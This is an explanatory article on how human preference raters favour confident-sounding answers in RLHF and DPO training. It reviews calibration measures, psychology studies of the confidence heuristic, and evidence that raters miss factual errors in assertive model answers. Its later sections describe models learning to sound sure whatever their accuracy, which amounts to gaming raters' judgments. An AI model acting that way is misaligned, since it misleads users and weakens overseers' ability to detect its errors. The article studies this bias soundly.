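# How human raters reward confident answers, and what this teaches AI models

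## What raters judge and what an assertive answer is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on the judgments of people who read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they think is better. This work is called preference annotation, and the people who do it are called raters, though many papers call them "annotators" or "crowdworkers".

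A rater sees little besides the text of an answer. They can tell at a glance whether it sounds sure, but may have to look things up to tell whether it is right. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters tend to disfavor answers that express uncertainty. Whether this tendency is a fault, and how much it matters, depends on how ratings affect training and on what "sounding sure" means.

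### From a rater's choice to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps in the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model to respond in question-and-answer form. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score an answer. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

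Raters usually compare two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic project used eight points, which rules out a tie. Before training, developers commonly discard the size of the preference and keep only which answer won. An answer that won because its rival was false then counts as much as one that won because it sounded slightly more confident. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the best of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong.

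The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that turns a whole answer into a single number, its reward r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a rater prefers A is one half when both answers have equal rewards, and it approaches one as A's reward increases relative to the other's. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the raters' choices by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the comparisons.

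Solving the formula for the rewards gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), which converts any preference rate into a reward difference. In the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters chose texts with uncertain wording 9% less often than plainly worded ones in direct comparison. If that means 45.5 wins against 54.5 in a hundred comparisons, the reward difference is ln(54.5 / 45.5), or about 0.18. A three-to-one preference would give 1.10. The 0.18 difference is small, but a reward model that has learned it will apply it to every answer it scores.

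In the RLHF step, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers, with both measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. Its implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference copy. Any bias in the raters' choices therefore enters training under either method. Language models now make many of these comparisons instead of people, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

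What a rater judges also depends on the instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), raters compared two versions of an assistant on 120 questions, judging only how well each put its uncertainty into words. They were told to ignore whether the answers were correct. Raters who are asked only to pick the better answer must decide for themselves how much weight to give truth, tone and usefulness.

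### One question answered four ways

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a trivia question about the capital of Vanuatu, an island state in the Pacific. The correct answer is Port Vila, and their wrong answer was Luganville, the country's second-largest city. An assistant might reply in any of four ways, each ending with a closing summary that states what the model concluded.

| Version | Answer | Closing summary |
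|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. | Port Vila is the capital. |
| Sure and wrong | The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. | Luganville is the capital. |
| Hedged and right | I'm not certain, but I think the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. | Port Vila is my best guess, and it needs checking. |
| Hedged and wrong | I'm not certain, but I think the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. | Luganville is my best guess, and it needs checking. |

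A one-line answer hardly needs a closing summary, but the summary of a long answer can differ from the body and may leave out a doubt stated there.

### Assertiveness, confidence, accuracy, fluency and calibration

Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds to a reader, regardless of how likely it is to be right. It depends on the wording, so the natural way to measure it is to ask readers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) did this by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to give each of 10,000 expressions a confidence score between 0 and 100. The expressions were sampled from 40,000 that language models had written at different levels of certainty. Accuracy is whether the claim is true. The two sure answers about Vanuatu are equally assertive, but only one is accurate.

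A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its own text. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this probability from confidence that the model states in words ("I am 80% sure") and from behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer. The three can differ. A model might give Luganville only a slightly higher probability than Port Vila and still write, without hedging, that the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville, and the rater sees only that sentence.

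Fluency, the ease with which a text reads, is also different from confidence, though easy to mistake for it. An expression of doubt can be idiomatic, and the raters who compared two assistants on 120 questions judged such expressions partly on their "naturalness".

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The invented figures below show two models that each make 100 claims at three levels of confidence.

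| Stated confidence | True claims out of 100, Model X | True claims out of 100, Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 70 |
| 70% | 70 | 55 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 |

Model X is calibrated, while Model Y is overconfident at every confidence level, by 20, 15 and 5 percentage points. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of claims at each level. For Model Y it is about 13 points. An underconfident model states confidence that is too low, such as 50% for claims of which 90% are true.

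A model can be well calibrated and still uninformative. Suppose Model Z states 70% confidence for all 300 of its claims, and 210 are true. It matches Model X in overall accuracy and has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell true claims from false ones. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), does distinguish the two models. Model X scores 0.18 and Model Z scores 0.21, where lower is better.

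Calibration is also a property of many claims together, so none of the four answers about Vanuatu is calibrated or miscalibrated on its own. A rater who compares two of them cannot observe calibration.

### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

A hedge is wording, such as "I think" or "maybe", that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. Some papers call it a weakener. A strengthener, such as "I'm certain", raises the commitment. A plain statement has neither. Zhou and colleagues examined the output of nine language models and identified 105 different hedges, 76 strengtheners, and some mixed expressions that readers interpreted in different ways.

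Readers treat plain statements as confident. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people 106 trivia questions each, with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The participants decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain opening, but after a hedge they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The sure answers about Vanuatu therefore count as assertive even without "I'm certain".

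Hedges fall into three kinds, which differ in how informative they are. The simplest expresses doubt about oneself, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila." It warns the reader without indicating how large the doubt is or where it comes from. It may not even reflect doubt, because people also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

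Another kind gives a probability or a range, as in "a 70% chance that it's Port Vila" or "between 100 and 150 species". This can be much more exact than words. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. But speakers often round figures, and a number from a machine can seem more precise than it is.

The most specific kind of hedge identifies a gap in the evidence, such as "I'm working from memory and haven't checked a current source," so the reader knows what to check. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes specific hedges from vague ones in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply reports what others have suggested and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI lists a reply that only calls the matter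 speculative and hard to say as a violation. Both replies admit uncertainty, but only the approved one gives the user useful information.

### What a rater who values truth should prefer

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes in this order: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set the same standard for reward models that are capable at the task in question. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they write it as

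r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

In the Vanuatu example, the order from best to worst is confident and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Hedging therefore lowers the rank of a correct answer slightly and raises that of a wrong one. The scoring prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reserves its lowest score, 1 out of 5, for answers that are confident and entirely wrong. It defines an answer as confident if it expresses no uncertainty.

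This order assumes that the rater knows whether the answer is right. A rater who doesn't know must weigh the chances. Let q be the probability that the answer is right, g the amount by which a confident right answer is better than a hedged right one, and l the amount by which a hedged wrong answer is better than a confident wrong one. The confident wording is the better bet when q × g > (1 − q) × l, which means q > l / (g + l). If g and l are equal, the answer only has to be more likely right than wrong. If a confident error is four times as bad as a needless hedge, the threshold rises to 80%.

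Reasonable raters can weigh these downsides differently. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong capital in a pub quiz, and OpenAI also asks its models to express doubt more explicitly when the stakes are high. Raters may also disagree about how to express doubt. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, but a rater who has to make a decision may well want a number.

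Refusals are even harder to judge. Under the five-point prompt, an answer that declines or amounts to "I don't know" gets a 3, while an unconfident and entirely wrong answer gets a 2. In an example with a difficult mathematics problem, however, OpenAI labels a flat "This question is too hard for me" a violation, as it does a confident wrong solution. A flawed solution that points out its own doubtful assumption has only "minor issues". This reverses the general ranking of hedged wrong answers and refusals, presumably because the flawed solution shows the user where to continue.

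In the sense that matters for training, bias is a change in rating caused by how sure the answer sounds, with correctness and usefulness held fixed. None of the disagreements above meets this definition. A rater who prefers the sure and right answer to the hedged and right one may find it more useful, so that preference is weak evidence of bias. Preferring the sure and wrong answer to the hedged and wrong one is much stronger evidence, because both name Luganville and the hedged version at least advises the reader to check. A rater who cannot verify either answer and takes tone as a clue in good faith still shows the bias, since the definition concerns causes, not blame.

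To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to change the wording and keep the claim the same. Fein and colleagues do this with reward models by putting the same answer after "The answer is" and after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The 9% gap in the preference datasets doesn't come from a controlled comparison like this, so the texts with hedges may also have been worse in other ways. In a separate test of nine models by Zhou and colleagues, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. If the texts in the datasets differed in a similar way, some of the gap could come from raters correctly noticing that the hedged text was worse.

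## Why people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, and when they stop

Human advisers and witnesses are also often more confident when they know more, so it is hard to tell whether listeners are responding to their confidence or their knowledge. To vary confidence and accuracy separately, psychologists scripted what the adviser or witness says. In these experiments, people tend to trust the more confident speaker at first. Whether they keep trusting that speaker depends largely on whether they find out who was right.

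### The confidence heuristic

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme adviser was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001), an early account of the research, reports that two thirds would rather have hired the extreme adviser, although both advisers had correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks out of 24.

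The second and third experiments showed that students thought the extreme adviser knew more. In the third, confidence also affected how many correct predictions they believed each adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The third experiment suggested that students who enjoy effortful thinking preferred the extreme adviser more than other students did, so the shortcut doesn't seem to be simple laziness.

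### What happens when a confident speaker is wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found a limit to this advantage. Jarrett (2007) describes the paper's two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. When the testimony contained no known error, a witness who was absolutely sure seemed more credible than one who admitted uncertainty. In other versions, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room, and the confident witness seemed less credible than the uncertain one.

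In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) explain the reversal by a presumption of calibration. With no other information, people assume that a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of being right. Once they can compare that confidence with the facts, they judge how well the two match. The predictions of this account, called the calibration hypothesis, differ from those of the confidence heuristic only when the listener knows something about the speaker's accuracy.

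### Guessing weights with and without feedback

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, compared the two accounts by controlling what people could learn about their adviser. In Study 1, 184 participants, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound intervals between 90 and 230 pounds, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The adviser named one interval and said how confident he or she was in it. Participants believed that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Better estimates raised participants' chances of winning $100.

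Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who was either confident or hesitant and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence and hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the correct interval and inaccurate ones always missed it by two to four intervals. Participants learned the person's actual weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, all advisers gave correct advice without a confidence rating, and participants got no feedback, to test whether the adviser's influence lasted.

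Sah and colleagues measured credibility as the average of six ratings, such as "I trusted my advisor", on a five-point scale. They measured persuasiveness as how far a participant's estimate moved after the advice, divided by the original distance between estimate and advice. For example, if someone first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 164, persuasiveness would be 14/20, or 0.7.

When feedback was free, confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 for credibility if they were confident and 3.67 if they were hesitant, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were hesitant. Persuasiveness depended on accuracy, at 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference to it.

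Study 2 used five photographs and 377 participants. Some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy feedback before each photograph with one of the lottery tickets they were trying to earn. The table gives the scores of confident and hesitant advisers, averaged across accurate and inaccurate advisers.

| Feedback | Credibility: confident | Credibility: hesitant | Persuasiveness: confident | Persuasiveness: hesitant |
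|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 3.54 | 3.20 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | no significant difference | no significant difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Neither difference in the free-feedback row is statistically significant. As in Study 1, confident advisers who were wrong received the lowest credibility rating, 2.39. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and they moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's estimate. Their credibility ratings were more cautious than their behavior. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when feedback had shown that the adviser was right, but they followed the advice about as closely in both conditions.

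When participants had to buy feedback, they also checked confident advisers less. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. On average, participants bought it 1.58 times out of five for hesitant advisers and 0.63 times for confident ones, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. Declining was often sensible, because feedback cost a ticket, half the most that one photograph could earn, and came only after the final estimate. But participants followed confident advisers more closely and checked them less, so a confident adviser's errors had more influence and were less likely to be discovered.

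Among participants who never bought feedback, persuasiveness was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for hesitant ones. Among those who did, it was 0.67 and 0.68, respectively. This contrast is weaker evidence than the rest because participants chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers may have already differed from non-buyers.

Price and Stone's students had also received feedback, yet they preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons. The students had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own, so they may have paid less attention to accuracy. The advisers' confidence also differed by only 15 percentage points, for example 65% against 80%, which may have been too little for the overconfidence to stand out. And both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, 18 of 24.

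The extreme adviser may even have looked better on most individual stocks. Suppose the moderate adviser always stated 75% confidence and the extreme adviser always stated 90%. The extreme adviser would then have been closer to the outcome on the 18 stocks they both got right, so a student who kept score stock by stock would have seen the extreme adviser win 18 times out of 24. The moderate adviser would have been closer on the other six, by enough to have the better Brier score overall (0.188 against 0.210). Students may therefore have preferred the extreme adviser partly because they scored the advisers poorly, and not only because they used a shortcut that ignores accuracy.

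### Which expressions of uncertainty people dislike

People don't react in the same way to all expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure" or a 30% confidence rating. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the advice. One adviser would say that the Chicago Cubs will win the game, and another would add "I am not sure, but I think". Others included the uncertainty in the forecast itself, giving the Cubs "a 57 percent chance" of winning or predicting that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

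Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure". They didn't mark down ranges, numerical probabilities or statements that one outcome was "more likely", and sometimes rated them higher than certain advice. When choosing between two advisers, most were inclined to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was that they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

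The difference probably arises because "I am not sure" describes the speaker and could mean that they know little, while "a 57 percent chance" describes the game and takes some knowledge to give. Raters might therefore react differently to the vague and specific hedges that OpenAI distinguishes.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies, they then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advice for a bonus. Some saw only the best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

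In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In the largest, with 3,842 participants, people chose the model's guess 30.4% of the time without an interval and 33.1% with one. In a study about other people's preferences, the share rose from 34.8% to about 41%, whether the interval was the narrower 75% one or the wider 95% one. Participants in that study also rated the same guesses from the adviser as more accurate when they came with an interval.

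Intervals helped partly by showing people that their own guesses were implausible. In the preferences study, the share choosing the adviser's guess rose from 36.3% to 46.3% when the participant's own guess lay outside the 95% interval, but didn't rise when it lay inside.

An interval can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's best guesses were random numbers between 13 and 26 hits. Adding an interval still raised how often participants chose the adviser, from 31.1% to 35.4%. Giving an interval can therefore make a speaker seem competent when they aren't, just as a confident tone can.

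These results may not apply to every question raters see. Nobody can know the score of a game in advance, so an adviser who gives a range looks realistic. But the capital of Vanuatu is a settled fact, so someone who says there is a 70% chance that it's Port Vila may look uninformed.

### When it is rational to trust confidence

Taking confidence as evidence of accuracy is reasonable if confident speakers are right more often. Suppose 200 people each answer a question, and half sound confident while half sound hesitant. If 80 of the confident people and 50 of the hesitant people are right, then 65% of all the answers are right, compared with 80% of the confident ones.

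A listener who can't check an answer should start at 65% and adjust for how the speaker sounds. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

P(right | confident) = P(confident | right) × P(right) / P(confident)

Of the 200 speakers, 130 are right, which is 65%. Half of the speakers sound confident, and 80 of those 100 are right, so a confident tone raises the chance that an answer is right from 65% to 80%. Of the 100 who sound hesitant, 50 are right, so a hesitant tone lowers the chance to 50%.

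The tone is informative because people who are right sound confident more often (61.5%) than people who are wrong (20 out of 70, or 28.6%). Suppose the hesitant speakers learn to sound confident without learning anything else, and those who are right learn it as often as those who are wrong.

| Hesitant speakers who have learned to sound confident | Confident answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
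|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Half | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 130 | 70 | 65% |

In the last row everyone sounds confident, so the rule gives 1 × 0.65 / 1 = 0.65, and the listener learns nothing from the tone. A listener who relies on every confident answer now accepts 70 errors instead of 20. One who notices the change and stops relying on tone avoids being misled by it, but loses a useful way to tell better answers from worse ones.

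Confidence is more informative under some conditions than others. Wixted and Wells (2017) found that when eyewitnesses first identify a suspect under proper testing conditions, high-confidence identifications are surprisingly accurate and low-confidence ones are prone to error. Incentives matter too. In *The persuasive power of knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) describe a fuller version of the confidence heuristic, in which people are confident when they know they are right and their confidence then persuades others. They tested it on pairs of participants with common interests, who had little reason to bluff each other.

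Competition gives speakers a reason to overstate their confidence. Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) describes an experiment by Don Moore in which volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the estimate. More confident advisers found more buyers, and the advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. This escalation disappeared when the guessers only had to decide whether to buy.

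### How readers judge chatbot answers

A chatbot's tone is informative only if it varies with accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old, but the main findings are about the readers.

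The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, these participants mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

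In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants thought an answer least likely to be correct when the explanation said "I am not sure", more likely with "I am somewhat sure" and most likely with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones 24 to 34 words, and the briefest version was a nine-word statement of the answer and its certainty. But participants were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with the long explanations (average AUC 0.54) than with the nine-word statement (0.57).

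Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model with an informative tone by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Readers' estimates became better calibrated, and their discrimination improved. This fits the Bayes example, in which listeners do well to respond to tone as long as it is connected with accuracy. However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know what to replace it with.

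Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested what happens when readers learn the truth. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, a physics calculation or a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or plainly wrong. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a chat bubble, or wording with source icons. A control group saw no indicator, and another group saw only the source icons.

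Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. In the same analysis, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the confidence indicator had a small effect on perceived accuracy, about as large as the effect of actual correctness.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust. Trust in right and wrong answers had differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation beforehand, and now differed by nearly two standard deviations. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among participants who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues report that confident wrong answers caused especially large drops, as the calibration hypothesis would suggest.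 But high confidence had raised trust before participants learned whether the answer was right, so some of the difference may only reflect a higher starting point.

People interpret even a confidence percentage in different ways. In eight interviews that preceded the experiment, some people took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. In a separate survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, only 14 said they always verify answers.

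### The rater's position

Most raters never learn whether an answer was right, much like Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, who followed confident advisers closely whether or not the advice was accurate. A rater who can look things up is closer to the participants who could pay for feedback, except that the rater spends time instead of money. If confidence discourages checking here too, raters will look up the hedged answer and accept the assertive one without checking it, which would help explain why they miss factual errors in assertive answers.

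An expert rater, or one with an answer key, has something like free feedback, but the conditions still differ from those in the experiments. There, a witness or adviser who made a confident error lost credibility for later statements. A rater often doesn't know which model wrote an answer, and the next answer may come from a different one, so the rater can mark down the error but can't learn to trust that model's confidence less.

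Raters who know part of a subject may judge an answer by their own opinions instead of by its confidence. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, by Pescetelli and Yeung, explores the hypothesis that people who get no feedback learn whom to trust from how often an adviser agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own judgment. A rater who did this would catch confident errors on familiar topics, but would miss them on unfamiliar topics or when the rater shares the model's misconception.

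Comparing two answers also resembles Moore's advice market, where confident advisers won buyers from their rivals. A single rater can do well by favoring the more assertive answer. In the Bayes example, if a confident and a hesitant answer contradict each other and exactly one is right, the confident one is right 80% of the time, assuming that the two speakers' errors are independent. On the same assumption, the figure is about 71% with the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues found for answers with strengtheners and with hedges. But these choices become training data, and if they teach a model to sound confident whether or not it knows the answer, the next group of raters will face the situation in the last row of the table, where a confident tone carries no information.

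## Factual errors that raters miss in assertive answers

If raters trust a confident tone and check confident answers less, they should miss more of the errors in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023; ICLR 2024) by having language models write cautious and assertive answers to the same prompts. Their paper is still the most direct evidence on the question.

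A factual error can fail to lower an answer's score because the rater doesn't notice it, or because the rater notices it but gives it little weight. The average cost of an error depends on both:

average loss of score = P(rater notices the error) × loss of score when the rater notices it

Suppose raters deduct one point on a five-point scale when they notice an error, but only one rater in five notices it. The error then lowers the average score by 0.2 points. An error that every rater notices but considers trivial could lower the average by the same amount. The two cases can't be told apart from the scores alone, but they need different remedies. Raters need more time, knowledge or sources if they miss errors, and different instructions if they notice errors but dismiss them.

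### How much each kind of error lowers a score

Hosking and colleagues began with ten kinds of error that any chatbot should avoid: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, exceeding a chatbot's limits (for example, by offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting or length requirements, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A summary that misstates the original article is inconsistent with the request, even if what it says is true.

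The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some by people. One group of raters from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, marked which kinds of error each text contained. A separate group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues used a Lasso regression to find out which errors the scores reflected. This method predicts the score from the error marks and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how many points a text loses for that kind of error. Six of the ten kinds had a nonzero weight, and the other four were the rarest. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

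The regression may understate how much raters care about facts, because it relies on one group to find the errors and another to react to them, and either group may miss them. Suppose that 20 of 100 texts contain a factual error, each group independently notices a fifth of these errors, and raters take off a full point for each error they notice. The four texts that the first group marks would lose 0.2 points on average, and the other 96 would lose 0.03, so the regression would give factual errors a weight of only about 0.17. Real raters probably tend to notice the same obvious errors, which would raise the weight. Still, a refusal is much easier to notice than a false date, so some of the difference in weight must come from how often raters notice each one. Raters also agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94).

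The raters' error marks also depended on their general impression of a text. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced answer a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer that influences how they judge particular errors. A confident tone could therefore hide errors by improving the first impression.

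The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores matched the marked errors more closely than the other group's did. The researchers attribute this to priming, in which a checklist of errors makes raters give errors more weight. But even without priming, people's scores would match their own error marks better than a stranger's, so the size of the priming effect is unclear. Raters also preferred longer texts, up to the point where repetition became a problem.

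### Cautious and assertive answers to the same prompts

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions that raters didn't see. One told the model to sound cautious, defensive and unsure, as if it knew little about the subject. Another told it to sound authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if it were very knowledgeable. A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language, while the baseline had no added instruction. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, wrote 1,500 answers in total.

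Again, one group of raters marked errors and another scored quality, while a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The authors checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out refusals, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The share flagged is the rate of errors the raters marked divided by the rate the authors found.

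| Instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: authors | Share flagged | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: authors | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
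| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

Raters flagged about a fifth as many factual errors as the authors did in baseline answers, more than half as many in cautious answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. By the authors' count, assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but a developer who relied on the raters would conclude that they contained less than a third as many.

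Raters flagged factual errors at similar rates in answers with simple and complex language. In a later account of the study, *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) concludes that assertiveness biases raters but complexity doesn't seem to.

The instructions asked raters to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. This estimate is based on what Hosking and colleagues paid, which was £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour. Three minutes is enough time to read both answers and perhaps look up one or two claims, so raters had to choose what to check.

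### Weak points of the comparison

The flagged shares compare two overall rates, so they don't show whether raters flagged the same answers as the authors. Some flags may have been false alarms. In the first experiment, raters marked factual errors in 8.3% of the texts written by people, more than for any of the models. A hesitant tone may also make a correct claim look wrong, so the 57% for cautious answers could overstate how many real errors raters found. If the authors' subset was representative, raters missed at least 91% of the factual errors in assertive answers, and any false alarms would make that share higher.

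The authors' error rates are based on few answers. The rates are consistent with 12 factual errors in 59 baseline answers, 6 in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive answers. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at about 6% to 25% for cautious answers and 15% to 37% for assertive ones. Suppose the raters' figures are exact and the authors' rates are at the ends of the intervals that most narrow the gap, 25% for cautious answers and 15% for assertive ones. Raters would then have flagged 29% as many errors as the authors in cautious answers and 14% as many in assertive ones. The difference between cautious and assertive answers would remain, but the difference between baseline and assertive answers might not.

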